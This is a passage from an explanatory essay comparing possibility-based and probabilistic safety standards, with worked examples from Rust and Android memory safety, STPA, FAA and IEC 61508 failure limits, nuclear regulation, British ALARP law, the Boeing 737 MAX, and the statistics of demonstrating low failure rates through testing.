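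The evidence that connectors have reduced deaths is weak. Evidence from before the redesign comes largely from reports of individual cases, and hospitals rarely counted near misses or the total number of injections, so we don't know how often the error happened. The error is also so rare that a few years without a death are weak evidence of improvement. If a country averaged one such death every five years, it would go five years without any about 37% of the time even if nothing had changed. Hospitals introduced new packaging, training and rules over the same period, so a fall in deaths could have several causes. A laboratory can test whether two connectors join, but not how often staff will use an adapter.

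### Rust's rule for every possible caller

The designers of the programming language Rust apply something close to the possibility standard to software. They want to rule out memory corruption. A program keeps data in numbered slots in memory. If it reserves ten slots for a name and writes an eleventh letter, it may overwrite the next slot. C and C++, the older languages used for much of the world's system software, generally allow this, and attackers can sometimes choose the extra text so that the program runs their commands. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects many such programs and adds checks that stop others before they corrupt memory.

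Some tasks, such as controlling hardware directly, need operations the compiler can't check, which a programmer can perform inside a block marked "unsafe". amcrypto, an unofficial guide to the language, lists five operations the block permits, including following a raw memory address, and notes that the compiler's other checks stay on. Library authors usually wrap the block in an ordinary function so that other programmers can call it without writing unsafe code.

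The official language reference, in Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*, makes the author of the unsafe block responsible for all of these callers. The code is sound if no safe code that uses it can trigger "undefined behaviour", meaning behaviour about which the language makes no promises. Memory corruption is the main worry here. In symbols, a library M is sound if

B(c, M) = 0 for every program c written in safe Rust,

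where B equals 1 if running c with M can cause undefined behaviour. The set of uses contains every safe program anyone could write, including foolish ones.

Suppose a library function returns the first item in a list and, to save time, skips the check for an empty list. If every existing program passes it a non-empty list, nothing goes wrong. The function is still unsound, because someone could pass an empty list and make it read memory that belongs to something else. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust programmers require all code to be sound, so this function would violate them even if nobody ever passed it an empty list.

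The author can repair the function by adding the check, or mark the whole function unsafe so that the compiler rejects any call from outside an unsafe block. Marking it leaves the dangerous use possible and makes the caller responsible for avoiding it, as a warning label would. Unlike with a label, the caller can't overlook the mark, because code that ignores it won't compile.

The rule is demanding, but according to *Pre-RFC*, a draft safety standard posted on the Rust developers' forum, the definition gives programmers no practical guidance on which functions to declare unsafe. The official list of undefined behaviours is also incomplete, and Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do, so a programmer can follow every known rule and still miss a source of undefined behaviour.

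Even Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses, has contained flaws. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft laboratory found several with an AI-powered scanner, including some that let entirely safe code trigger undefined behaviour. In each, unsafe code relied on something it should not have. Some of it assumed that other code would not "panic" (Rust's term for stopping on an error), and could be left with a half-finished operation if it did. Some assumed that functions supplied by the user were correct. For instance, a sorting routine might rely on the user's comparison function being consistent, although a safe program can supply one that ranks A above B and B above A. The rest relied wrongly on the underlying system. Bae still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping.

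### What happened to Android's flaws

Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. According to Google (2024), memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Memory flaws' share of the total can fall because other flaws have increased, so the absolute numbers matter too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 in 2024, which Google extrapolated from the 27 it had counted by that September. If the shares and counts cover the same reports, other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114. Had they stayed at 70, memory flaws would still have fallen to roughly 34% of the total, so most of the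 fall in their share comes from a drop in reported memory flaws.

It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to the new languages. Google didn't maintain a second Android in C++ for comparison, and its engineers were improving the old code at the same time. Old code also gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. In Google's model, the density of flaws in code that is t years old, compared with new code, is

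e^(−t/λ),

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. If λ is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Some of the flaws of 2019 would have disappeared in any language. But if the team had kept adding C++ at the old rate, new flaws would have replaced them, which is why Google gives so much credit to changing the language of new code.

The counts also depend on who is looking for flaws. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, explains that they come from Android's security bulletins and include both outside reports and Google's own findings. They don't include flaws that nobody has found. Monthly totals also vary too widely for one month to show much about the trend. Google fixed 25 vulnerabilities in the October 2026 update, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and 216 in November, according to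 Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026).

Vander Stoep also compares the languages by vulnerabilities per line of code. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for its C and C++ code was close to 1,000 per million. Chance alone can't explain the gap, even though one flaw is a tiny sample. If we treat flaws as random events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Rust is about 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A more serious problem is that people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, and the flaws found in Rust's own standard library suggest that some errors stay hidden for a long time.

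About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. If those 200,000 lines had memory flaws at the same rate as the historical C and C++ code, we would expect around 200 flaws rather than the one found. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have fewer flaws because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, reviewers examine them closely, and programmers can reason about each block separately. He opposes banning unsafe blocks because an operating system has to communicate with hardware and with code in other languages.

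The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a library called CrabbyAVIF, which Google caught before any public release. On many phones it would have been harmless anyway, because Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with forbidden zones. A program that writes past the end of a block crashes instead of corrupting adjacent memory. The team kept this barrier even though Rust was supposed to make such overflows impossible.

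The old code remains dangerous. The worst flaw fixed in the November 2026 Android update was a memory error in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice, and attackers might be able to exploit it without the owner touching the phone. Cybernews reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix. Google has also started to replace small parts of its phones' modem software. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) describes a new Rust component that reads internet address records, inside firmware with tens of megabytes of C and C++. Rust prevents memory errors in that component's safe code, but not in the code around it.

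### Searching for unsafe actions with STPA

Engineers can exclude a dangerous use only after someone has identified it. Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes a method for doing this, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its users describe a system as a set of human or mechanical controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that could lead to a hazard.

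For the press, the analyst first identifies the loss, a crushed hand, and the hazard, the ram closing on a space a hand can reach. The analysis assumes worst-case surroundings, so it doesn't count operators' care in the design's favor. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a constraint on the whole system: the ram must not close while a hand can be between the dies.

The analyst then draws the controllers. The operator presses the buttons, an electrical circuit engages the clutch or applies the brake, and a supervisor sets the pace of work. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe.

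| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action at the press |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it | The circuit engages the clutch while a hand is between the dies |
| The controller doesn't give it | The circuit fails to apply the brake when an operator lets go of a button |
| The timing or order is wrong | The circuit applies the brake too late to stop the ram before a hand arrives |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The circuit releases the brake before the ram has stopped |

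Each entry becomes a more specific constraint, for example that the circuit must keep the brake on until the ram has stopped. The analyst then works out how the circuit could violate that constraint. A two-hand control detects only that something is pressing both buttons, and the designer infers from this that no hand is between the dies. That inference can be wrong if a button is tied down or a second person is at the press. Leveson calls a controller's picture of what it controls a process model. At Quintinshill every lever worked, but the signaller's process model left out the train on the main line.

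STPA assigns no probabilities to any of this, partly because the numbers are often poor. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that multiply together component failure probabilities that were only assumed or asserted to be low, then ignore the result because it looks tiny. Suppose two guards each fail once in a thousand strokes. If the failures are independent, both guards fail together once in a million strokes. But if a missed inspection disables both guards on one stroke in ten thousand, the real rate is about a hundred times higher.

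Probabilities of component failure also don't cover accidents in which no component fails. Engineers can measure how often a brake wears out, but an error in a circuit's design is present from the start and causes harm whenever certain conditions arise. Leveson adds that engineers now have less time to learn about new products. In the early twentieth century, she writes, a basic discovery took an average of thirty years to become a commercial product, but by 2011 it took two or three.

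A team with a hundred unsafe control actions and a limited budget has to choose which to address first. Without probabilities, it can rank them by the severity of the loss, but it may then spend months on a bizarre scenario before addressing a common one. The team could use STPA to find the scenarios and estimate probabilities afterwards, where it has decent data. This order would still prevent the team from discarding a scenario early because it sounded unlikely. Starting while the design is still on paper also helps, since many constraints take little work to satisfy at that stage.

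STPA is systematic only about what the analyst includes. The analyst asks the four questions about each command in the diagram, so any command missing from the diagram goes unexamined. The analysis can also miss dangers that lead to losses the analyst didn't list. An analyst who studied the new refrigerators of the 1930s and listed only poisoning and fire as losses could have examined every valve and switch without considering damage to the ozone layer.

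## How probabilistic safety standards work

Under a probabilistic standard, someone must choose a limit, and the designer must then show that the product stays within it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published the reasoning behind its figures for large airliners, so both steps are easy to follow.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

An airliner's designers must analyse its failure conditions, meaning the effects that one or more faults can have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all control over its pitch. For the worst of these, the limit is about one occurrence per billion flight hours. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, the figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours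 and estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system hazards on Concorde should cause fewer severe accidents than

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,000 per flight hour.

Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check this total proved laborious. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

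1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

All the inputs were rough. If an airliner has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, their combined probability is three times what the regulators intended. Even so, the limit has not changed. The FAA explains that airliners designed with these figures and its other design rules have had an acceptable record in service. The limit has also spread to aircraft very unlike Concorde. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply it to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over crowded areas.

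Less severe failures may happen more often.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

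The limits are approximate. For the hazardous and catastrophic classes, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, because component failure rates are rarely known precisely enough to justify a stricter cutoff.

In words, a catastrophic failure condition should be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur during the life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose 2,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 150 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit then has about a 14% chance of occurring at least once. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, we would expect 15 catastrophes. The FAA says the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

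### Two channels and a shared power supply

Engineers estimate such a small probability by breaking the failure down into more common failures whose rates they know. They often draw a fault tree, which has the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose two computers, A and B, can each control an aircraft's pitch, and the crew loses control only if both fail. Each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities. For a one-hour flight this gives

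P(A) × P(B) = 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the limit.

Now suppose that both computers draw power from one supply, C, which fails once in 10 million hours. Control is lost if A and B both fail, or if C fails. The OR gate adds the two probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small:

P(A) × P(B) + P(C) = 1 in 10 billion + 1 in 10 million ≈ 1 in 10 million.

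The design now misses the limit by a factor of about a hundred. Making both computers ten times more reliable would hardly change the total, because the power supply accounts for nearly all of it.

Separate power supplies would remove this common cause but not others. The FAA's examples include leaking fluid, a local fire, a sensor that feeds several systems and a mistake in maintenance. Let p be the failure rate of each computer and β the share of its failures that also disable the other one. For a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is roughly

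p² + βp.

With p at 1 in 100,000, the total stays below one in a billion only if β is less than about 0.009%, meaning that no more than one computer failure in 11,000 may have a cause that affects both computers. Few engineers could collect enough failures to check this.

Using different hardware or different programming teams for the two computers makes shared failures less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that such diversity improves reliability, but consider it very difficult to say by how much. Two teams can write different programs from the same mistaken specification. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

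Flight length also affects the result. On a ten-hour flight, each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million per flight. Dividing by ten hours gives one in a billion per hour, which is exactly the limit. On a one-hour flight, the rate for the same two computers was a tenth of the limit.

The problem is worse if a backup can fail without anyone noticing, since it may stay broken for many flights. One way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the probability that a backup is already broken at 1 in 1,000 or less. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, someone has to check it at least every 100 hours. If the main system and such a backup are the only protection against a catastrophe, the main system may fail no more than once in a million hours. Under the rules, an automatic monitor is preferable to an inspection, and manufacturers must first show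 that further protection is impractical.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic protection equipment in factories, chemical plants and railways, from emergency shutdown valves to automatic brakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a "horizontal" standard, meaning that it covers a technology rather than one industry. It grades each protective function by its safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Bell, a British safety official who chaired an international working group on the subject, gives each level's range of failure probability for functions that act only when something goes wrong. These ranges come from a 1993 draft. The published standard kept them and has separate ranges for functions that act often or continuously.

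| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous functions |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

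Suppose a chemical vessel overheats once every five years and will burst unless a valve opens. The company will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times the vessel overheats, so it must meet SIL 3.

Suppose also that the valve jams once in a hundred years on average, and that nobody notices until the next test. If workers test it once a year, a jammed valve stays jammed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action 0.5% of the time. This meets only SIL 2. If they test it every month, that falls to about 0.04%, and the design passes. This result depends on workers doing the monthly test for as long as the plant runs.

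A second valve would also help, but if each valve's sensor can shut the plant down on its own, a fault in either sensor can cause a needless shutdown. In the draft Bell describes, one two-channel design for SIL 2 shuts a plant down by mistake about once every 1.4 years. A three-channel design, which acts only if two channels agree, makes that mistake about once every 20 years. The difference affects safety as well as cost, because operators who have lost production to several false alarms have a motive to bypass the system.

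These calculations suit parts that fail at random, but not design errors such as mistakes in a program. Bell considers these errors and common-cause failures the main limit on how safe protective systems can be. For software, the standard therefore recommends design and checking methods that get stricter at higher levels. A manufacturer who claims SIL 3 for a program is mostly claiming to have followed these methods, not to have measured one failure in several thousand uses. The FAA takes a similar approach to aircraft systems too complex to test exhaustively.

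### The chance of a damaged reactor core

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals by comparing nuclear power with dangers people already faced. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living near a plant. The plant should also add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer for people in the surrounding area. If accidents of all kinds kill five in every 10,000 people a year, the limit on the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident is one in 2 million a year.

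An engineer can't easily design a pump to meet a limit on deaths among the neighbours, because the number of deaths also depends on the weather, the evacuation and much else. The regulator therefore also uses benchmarks that depend more directly on the plant's equipment. At each reactor, serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years, and a large release of radioactive material before the neighbours have time to leave should happen less than once in 100,000 years. A plant that only just meets the core-damage benchmark must prevent or delay a large release in at least nine out of ten such accidents. A country with a hundred reactors that only just meet the core-damage benchmark should expect one damaged core per century.

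Nuclear analysts include operators in their fault trees and estimate how often someone will skip a step or misread a display, because such mistakes can damage a reactor. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because their instruments led them to think the system was too full, and part of the core melted. The estimates are rough, since no one can run the same emergency thousands of times with real crews. But a poor estimate may be better than leaving operators out, which amounts to assuming they never make mistakes.

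### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even after a risk falls below a limit. Engineers usually call this aim "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The judges held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An employer may decline a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

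According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million a year, the HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually press for more precautions. Risks between these bounds can be tolerated, but only once they are as low as reasonably practicable.

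Suppose twenty workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and a new guard would reduce it to 1 in 50,000. Over ten years, the guard would prevent 0.036 deaths on average. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £72,000. A guard that costs £100,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer should probably fit it anyway, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. The employer probably wouldn't have to fit a guard that costs £2 million. The law doesn't specify how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate.

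This test provides a stopping point, which an instruction to remove every dangerous use lacks. British law once had no such stopping point for some machines. The Factories Act of 1937 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely. In 1955 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the case of a worker whose thumb had touched a grinding wheel. The judges held that the employer's duty was absolute, even if secure fencing made the wheel unusable. Parliament had in effect written a possibility standard, and the government later made special regulations so that factories could lawfully use grinding wheels.

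The HSE's bounds also depend on how willing the public is to accept a danger. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question about who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. They note that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations have too little data for a fault tree, or too many hazards to draw one for each. They instead use a risk matrix, a grid with grades of severity along one side and probability along the other. Each square has a colour or a label such as "low" or "medium". The overall risk grades in MIL-STD-882E come from such a grid.

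A risk matrix is quick to use but can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company gives all losses between £1 million and £10 million the same severity grade, and calls an event "likely" if its annual probability is above 1%. A fire would cost £9 million and has a 0.9% chance each year, so its expected cost is £81,000 a year. A flood would cost £1.1 million and has a 1.1% chance, so its expected cost is £12,100 a year. The matrix ranks the flood higher because the two have the same severity grade and only the flood counts as "likely". A manager who follows the matrix will deal with the flood first, although the fire's expected cost is nearly seven times as high.

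The grades also depend on how people divide up the hazards. "Fire" may get a high grade when it is listed as one hazard, but if it is split into twenty kinds of fire, each may be improbable enough to pass, even though the total chance of a fire is the same. The FAA warns of a related problem in aircraft, where failure conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic in combination.

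### Rules that set probability aside

Except under the general British test, each of these fields also has rules that a low probability alone can't satisfy. In aviation, the regulation in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable and not to result from a single failure. Designers following the guidance assume that any one component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". The shared power supply in the two-computer example would therefore be unacceptable even if it failed only once in a trillion hours.

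This rule is a possibility standard, but it covers only single component failures, not everything a person might do with an aircraft. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because of the reinforced door, which airlines had adopted to keep hijackers out. No component failed, so the rule did not cover the crash.

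The rule also has exceptions. Designers may ignore a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude, without hesitation, that it would not occur. The FAA does not let them use a probability calculation to reach this conclusion. Designers usually don't have to consider a single failure occurring together with extremely rare weather or other conditions. Separate regulations cover some dangers, such as pieces of a bursting engine flying into the fuselage.

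Industrial standards contain a similar rule. In the draft Bell describes, if a protective function has to meet SIL 4, a complex component such as a microprocessor must still perform it with two faults present. US regulations require a nuclear reactor's main safety systems to work despite any single failure.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, sets a stricter standard for the worst nuclear accidents. It requires designers to "practically eliminate" accidents that would release radioactive material early or in very large amounts. One example is the sudden rupture of the vessel that holds the reactor core, since no other barrier could be relied on to contain the consequences. The IAEA accepts proof either that such an accident is physically impossible or that experts can be highly confident it is extremely unlikely. The standard therefore allows for probability,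 even though "eliminate" suggests that the accident must be impossible. A designer who relies on probability needs strong evidence, and a low estimate alone is not enough.

US nuclear weapons have some of the strictest safety limits. Criteria from 1968 allow each weapon at most a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. The Defense Department separately requires "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident and to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised arming and launch.

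Such measures include features of the weapon itself. In many modern designs, a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. A switch called a strong link opens a path through the barrier only after it receives a particular pattern of signals, which lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Detonation also requires a component called a weak link, which breaks at a lower temperature than the strong link. In a fire, the weapon should therefore stop working before the barrier can fail. The need for such protection was clear by 1961, when a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

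The requirement for positive measures doesn't demand that unsafe use be impossible either, because procedures count as well as devices. One procedure forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon. Unlike the FAA's rule on single failures, these measures directly address deliberate misuse.

### Four seconds to respond

The FAA's strict rule on single failures applies only to failure conditions that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. That classification can depend on how people are expected to respond to the failure, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

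Boeing gave the MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing wanted the new model to feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s (Fortune, 2020). MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

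Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct a false activation. The US House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes, reports that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the condition "catastrophic". According to CBS News, six internal reports over several years recorded this result, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

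Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing assumed pilots could react in four seconds or less, which helped put the failure in the "major" class. Safety standards allow a major failure condition to occur up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and they allow a single failure to cause it. The assumption about pilots therefore loosened the numerical limit and meant that the rule against single failures did not apply. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail and let it act in more flight conditions, but did not repeat its safety assessments.

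Safety then depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose a fleet of 400 aircraft flies 3,000 hours each a year, and false activations occur at the highest rate allowed for a major failure, once in 100,000 hours. The fleet would have twelve false activations a year. If pilots responded too late to one in a hundred of them, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every eight years from this cause alone. That is one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition.

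The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors, so manufacturers don't put a figure like "once in a hundred times" into the calculation. If specialists judge that pilots will notice a problem and that responding won't overload them, the analyst may treat the correct response as certain. This avoids an invented number, but it has the same effect on the calculation as setting the probability of pilot error to zero.

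The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the accident crews' responses didn't match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, pointed out that the pilots had faced several alarms and alerts at once, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB also criticised the FAA, whose guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without giving clear direction on how multiple alerts might affect a crew.

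Complying with the rules did not guarantee safety either. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complained that both Boeing and the FAA had found the 737 MAX's certification compliant, "and people died". Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the crashes to failing to deal with the hazards of a single faulty sensor. They think all recent accidents caused by aircraft systems came from this kind of mistake in deciding what a system must guard against, and none from errors in carrying out the specification.

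The FAA's current guidance follows an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document pilots' response times clearly. Manufacturers should now consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for appropriate design. The method still does not include estimating the probability of crew error. Asking what would happen if the pilots took ten seconds to respond might have exposed Boeing's mistake, which a more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have done.

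### The standards compared

The standards use probabilities as low as one in a billion. Whether anyone can demonstrate probabilities that low is a separate question. The table lists each standard's numerical limits, the rules that apply regardless of those limits, and where the standard deals with people.

| Field | Numerical limit | Possibility rule | Treatment of human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
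| Airliners (FAA) | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure | Designers must minimise crew errors but don't estimate their probability; deliberate crashes fall outside the calculation |
| Industrial protection systems (IEC 61508) | From 1 failure in 10 uses at SIL 1 to 1 in 100,000 at the strict end of SIL 4 | Complex parts at SIL 4 must work despite two faults, in the draft Bell describes | Analysts must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and unauthorised actions when they list hazards |
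| Nuclear power | US benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, per reactor | US safety systems must work despite a single failure; the IAEA wants early or very large releases "practically eliminated" | Analysts estimate how often operators make errors; separate security rules cover sabotage |
| British workplaces (HSE) | Yearly risk of death normally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | None in the general test, though rules for particular machines can be stricter | Employers must allow for foreseeable carelessness when they decide what is reasonably practicable |
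| US nuclear weapons | 1 in a billion over each weapon's lifetime in normal conditions; 1 in a million per accident | "Positive measures" must prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident | "Positive measures" must also prevent inadvertent and unauthorised use, for example by keeping anyone from being alone with a weapon |

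## The argument tested premise by premise

The limits that regulators set for airliners and reactors depend on estimates of how often things go wrong. Estimates of human mistakes are often poor, and an engineer who distrusts them may prefer the possibility standard. Consider again the hospital whose clerks can erase its only copy of the patient records with a single command. Even if no clerk has ever done this by mistake, an engineer could argue that the software has a defect:

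1. With enough use, some clerk will eventually give the command by mistake.
2. Instructions and training will not reliably prevent it.
3. The hospital usually can't show that the mistake is improbable enough to ignore.
4. Anyone who wants to destroy the records will look for the command.

The engineer concludes that the hospital should change the software instead of relying on its clerks. Critics can object to each premise and to the step from the premises to the conclusion.

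### A rare mistake repeated a million times

Suppose a clerk has a probability p of erasing the records by mistake on any one command. The probability of avoiding the mistake is 1 − p for one command and, if the commands are independent, (1 − p)^n for n commands in a row. The probability of at least one erasure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million, the result is about 63% after the clerks type a million commands and about 95% after 3 million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the same formula for programs that receive a constant stream of inputs. A program that handles ten inputs a second handles a million in about 28 hours.

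One objection is that a system may never get "enough use". If p is one in a billion, a million commands give only a 0.1% chance of an erasure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that a system at the airliner limit has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet's lifetime. A prediction that the failure "will" occur would therefore be wrong for about nine fleets in ten.

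The formula also assumes that every command carries the same risk. Suppose instead that one clerk in a thousand makes the mistake once in a thousand commands, and the others never make it. The average risk per command is still one in a million. But a hospital with ten clerks probably employs no careless ones, and even some groups of a thousand include none. So if a thousand clerks each type a thousand commands, the chance of at least one erasure is now about 47%.

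These objections don't help a large organisation that keeps the same software for decades, since it will probably employ a careless clerk at some point. But they do limit the premise to fairly likely mistakes. A clerk could also throw the disk into a river, but if the chance is one in a trillion per working day, the hospital will almost certainly close before it happens. The premise therefore supports a standard that counts reasonably foreseeable uses, but gives little support to one that counts every physically possible use.

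### Rules that people know and break

The hospital could tell its clerks never to use the command. Factories provide some evidence on how well people follow such rules. Workers there sometimes disable machine guards, for instance by bridging the switch that stops a machine when its guard door opens.

Between 2020 and 2022, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety specialists, about people disabling safeguards on machines. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 81% thought that nobody should tolerate the practice, and 60% said that training in the companies they knew regularly covered it. They still estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 27% of the machines in those companies, including 10% where the safeguard was permanently disabled.

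These figures are estimates, and DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so they may not be typical. The survey also doesn't show that training fails, because the figure might have been higher without it. Managers' behaviour seems to matter too. Respondents estimated that safeguards were disabled on 33% of machines in companies where superiors tolerated this at least sometimes, and on 23% even where superiors did not. Some of the difference may have other causes, since stricter companies may buy machines with less annoying guards, or their workers may hide what they do.

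The comparison with the hospital is imperfect. A worker who disables a guard saves time, but a clerk gains nothing by erasing the records, so a rule against erasing them should be easier to follow. However, a clerk who knows the rule and agrees with it can still type the wrong command, and more instruction may do little to prevent that.

Instructions work better in small groups whose members check each other's work. A rule that two administrators must approve an erasure would catch more mistakes, although a tired administrator may approve whatever a trusted colleague has approved. The hospital should also make the software require both approvals, because otherwise it is relying on one more instruction.

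*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes a similar point about language models. Developers train these models to suppress harmful output, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this training must be imperfect because the models have huge numbers of rare defects. They recommend checks outside the model. Their reasoning differs from the argument about factory workers because those workers break rules they have learned, while a model may meet a situation that its training did not cover.

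### How much testing can show

The hospital might reply that its clerks are so careful that the problem isn't worth fixing. To support this, it could watch them at work and count mistakes. Suppose it observes n commands and sees none. If the true probability of a mistake is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

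(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials therefore support an upper bound of 0.3%. To support a bound of one in a million, the hospital would need 3 million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need over half as many trials again to make the same claim.

To support a claim that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, testers need to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand.

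Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a clean run should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the program and sees it run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t).

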